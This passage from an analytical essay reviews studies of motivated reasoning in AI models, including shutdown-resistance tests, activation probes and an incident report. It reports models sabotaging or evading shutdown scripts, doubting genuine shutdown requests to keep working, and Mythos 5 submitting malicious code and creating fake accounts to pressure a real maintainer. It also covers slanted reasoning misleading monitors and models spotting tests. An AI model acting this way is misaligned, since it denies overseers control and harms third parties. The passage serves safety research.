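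After training, Howe and Carroll added a "constitution", a list of principles that went against what the model had learned, to its instructions. The more training the models had received, the less they followed the constitution in every set-up, and the more their reasoning misread its principles or played down possible harms. One model was supposed to favor long-term benefit but chose an immediate payoff, writing, "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

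A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and these scores rose during training. When one of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, 27 scores matched Flash-Lite's exactly and 46 were within one point. Flash-Lite could see the constitution, so it may have rated some reasoning as more motivated just because the conclusion was forbidden. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, on about 60 test questions, so the results don't show how much the effect varies between training runs.

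The paired set-ups resemble a reversal of the stakes. A model that had learned to recommend gambles justified gambling under a constitution that called for safety, and a model that had learned to play safe justified safe choices under a constitution that called for risk. The model's leanings before training can't explain both results. But the constitution changed along with the reward, and Howe and Carroll did not vary the size of the reward, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the stakes.

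The experiment measured choices and justifications, not predictions. If rewards can change how a model interprets an explicit principle, they could plausibly also change how it interprets records of overseers' past actions, which are more ambiguous. However, developers can score forecasts against real outcomes during training, at least when the agent has not interfered, whereas this experiment did not reward accurate readings of the constitution.

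Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could accurately record slanted reasoning. Motivated reasoning can therefore mislead a monitor that reads it, even when the model conceals nothing.

### Detecting a slanted answer from inside the model

Developers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as well as its written reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for motivated reasoning in the activations of three small open models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert had picked a particular answer. They labeled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, and kept only cases where its written reasoning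 did not mention the hint.

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to recognize these cases. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe scored a motivated case above one that wasn't motivated 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was harder to tell motivated answers from answers that would have matched the hint anyway. On that task, the early probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a monitoring model that read the complete reasoning, and a probe applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor.

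Another probe predicted which answer the hint favored. In one model, its accuracy on four-choice questions was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance rate of 25% in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model may have returned to the hint as it settled on an answer, even though its reasoning never referred to the hint.

"Motivated" is used in a weak sense here, because the models earned nothing by agreeing with a hint and an expert's opinion can be good evidence. The study measured how hints influenced answers and did not vary what the models stood to gain or lose. Its method might still work for a baseline estimator. Developers could ask for the same forecast with λ stated as 0 and as 20, label the cases where the forecast fell, and train a probe to recognize them.

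Hints changed answers much more often on commonsense questions than on algebra problems. Predicting what overseers would have done is probably more like answering a commonsense question, since no calculation settles it.

### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

Thorstad reviews a 2026 shutdown study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

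Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions say to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The instructions give shutdown priority and explain how to comply | 100% |
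| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown request arrives after the model has finished its task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates resistance because it includes runs where the model did anything besides shut down, even if it only saved its work first. But some runs did involve sabotage, such as renaming the shutdown script or trying to make it unusable. With the clearest instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in every run.

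Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. The model was told to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. A commenter on the post suggests instead that models recognize that avoiding shutdown helps with their goals but give explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replies that a model trying to finish its assigned task is enough to explain the results. That is also the only motive in the fault-report example.

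In one version of the test, the model faced the threat of replacement, which gave it more to lose from shutdown. It still complied in all 1,000 runs, which suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3%. In another version, the shutdown request came only after the task was finished, so the model had nothing to gain by resisting. It always complied in that version, which is consistent with confusion about priorities, but also with an agent that resists only when doing so helps with its task.

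Gemini's reasoning included guesses about what its overseers wanted. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the instructions told it to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but 89% of those failures included this guess. The model may have been sincerely confused, or it may have been looking for a reading that let it continue. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't vary the value of finishing while keeping the instructions the same.

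Thorstad gives four reasons why such results provide little evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Continuing to solve math problems harms nobody, Schlatter and colleagues studied only one task, the persistent resistance came mostly from one model, and clearer instructions removed it in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test at Google DeepMind. These are fair objections to a prediction of catastrophe, but the last is incomplete because that test did not include Grok 4, the model in which resistance had persisted.

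### Doubting that the request is genuine

*ShutdownMod* covers a wider range of tasks, with 63,000 tests of seven models on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and on recorded sessions with software developers. The tests used six wordings of the shutdown request and gave the models a tool for checking that a request carried the operator's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

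A separate model labeled the reasons given in the non-compliant responses. The table shows the share of these responses that gave each main reason.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request is a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
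| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

A model that believes a shutdown request is forged has an excuse to keep working, so this doubt could help it finish its task. On Terminal-Bench, most of the doubts came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check when it had them. Skipping an easy check resembles leaving the memo about the overseers' policy unread.

Doubt about who sent a shutdown request seems to explain some of Qwen's non-compliance, but it can't explain all of it. In separate tests without the signature tool, the researchers planted forged shutdown requests in files that the models read during their tasks. Qwen correctly ignored all 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. Qwen's non-compliance with genuine requests on Terminal-Bench also rose to 47.5% without the tool. In the developer sessions, however, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed the signature.

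Some models misread the request in a way that favored continuing the task. One request was to stop because the model had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process. Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

One of the six requests included the information that the team had canceled the task and would not use the model's changes, so the model had less to gain by continuing. This request had the lowest non-compliance rate on all three sets of tasks. In the developer sessions, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain instruction to stop. This result would be expected if the potential gain affected compliance, but the request also gave a clear reason for stopping, which may have increased compliance by itself. In the tests without the signature tool, a manager's order to halt had the lowest rate instead.

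*ShutdownMod* measures acts and stated reasons, and it cautions that the labels do not establish a model's motivation. Each test begins when the request arrives, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant, even though the penalty λ|b − p| should detect that kind of interference.

### What Mythos 5 concluded about its target

In July 2026, during a test of its hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. In its reasoning, it treated the people it was targeting as simulated and therefore part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's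 intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better evidence would have changed the model's conclusion. They replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

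After about four additions, the model's answers usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

This suggests that an agent can answer direct questions accurately and still not act on its answers. Developers might get a better baseline estimate of the chance of shutdown by asking the model in a separate conversation than by taking one from its reasoning during a task. The separate estimate would help only if something outside the agent's reasoning, such as a penalty in training, made the agent's behavior depend on that estimate.

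Direct answers could be slanted too, especially when the evidence was weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and all the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human developers also use such files. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them.

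Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete tasks. But Mythos 5 may instead have learned to expect simulations, perhaps because it encountered many in training, and made poor arguments for what it already believed. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking it about the same maintainer in a task where attacking the project would not help. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the evidence but not the stakes. They found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task, without evidence to justify the change. This could be because it had a growing stake in the attack, or just because it had been acting on the same assumption for longer.

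In some other incidents, models had a better reason to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Overseers had told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model could still have been too slow to abandon the false belief.

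Models can also suspect that a test is checking whether they behave as intended, and this suspicion tends to make them more careful. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and raised the possibility of such a test in only 2%. Two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, tried this in less than 1% of runs but suspected a test much more often. The researchers could not determine how much of the drop came from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests.

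### A forecast that sets its own penalty

These studies differ in what they measured and in how close they came to varying the stakes.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Whether the stakes varied |
|---|---|---|
| Howe and Carroll | Choices and justifications | Partly: training rewarded opposite choices, but the constitution changed too |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Answers and activations | No, only the hints |
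| Schlatter and colleagues | Acts | Thorstad describes changes only to the instructions |
| Google DeepMind | Acts and reasoning | Yes, through replacement and the timing of shutdown |
| *ShutdownMod* | Acts and stated reasons | Only incidentally, through task cancellation |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Acts, answers and justifications | No, only the evidence |

None of these experiments used a model's forecast of its overseers' decision to set the model's penalty. Africa and Ting's experiment is closer to this setup because the models' grades for their own work determined their reward, but those grades were not forecasts of what anyone would do.

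Researchers could test the missing case by turning the fault-report example into a training exercise. The overseers would be a program with a fixed rule for deciding whether to shut the model down. Researchers could run each case with the report visible and with it concealed, which would let them observe the baseline, something they can't do with human overseers. In each case, the model would read the same records of past decisions, forecast the chance of shutdown with the report visible, and then choose whether to conceal the report.

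They would train three groups of copies, identical except for the source of b in the penalty.

| Source of b | Score for concealing the report and forecasting 0.1 | What the group would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own forecast | 9 | Ordinary error plus any distortion |
| The true baseline, 0.6 | −1 | Ordinary error |
| The forecast of a copy saved before training, assumed here to be 0.6 | −1 | Whether fixing the estimator removes the distortion |

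Leaving the report visible and forecasting 0.6 would score 4 in every group. If forecasts for the same new cases were lower in the first group than in the second, the difference would measure how much the penalty distorted them. Each trained copy would count as one observation. If the copies' average forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group, five copies per group would give the difference a standard error of about 0.03, so a shift of 0.1 would be fairly easy to detect.

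All three groups would also need some reward for accuracy, since otherwise nothing would keep the second group's forecasts close to the truth. Suppose the researchers subtract a(b − 0.6)² from the score, where b is now the model's own forecast, and let the model blur the report to make the chance of shutdown match that forecast. In the first group, a forecast that is too low by e then scores

4 + 10e − ae².

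The error with the highest payoff is 5/a, capped at 0.5, so it is 0.5 when a is 10 and 0.1 when a is 50. By varying a, the researchers could check whether trained models follow this pattern.

If λ varied during training and the instructions always stated its value, running the same cases with λ at 0 and at 20 would also show whether the model gives low forecasts because of the stakes or out of habit.

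A model might recognize the exercise as a test and forecast honestly in every group, which would hide any distortion. Cases based on real work could make this less likely. *ShutdownMod* asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their average estimate was 0.79 for the developer sessions, 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench.
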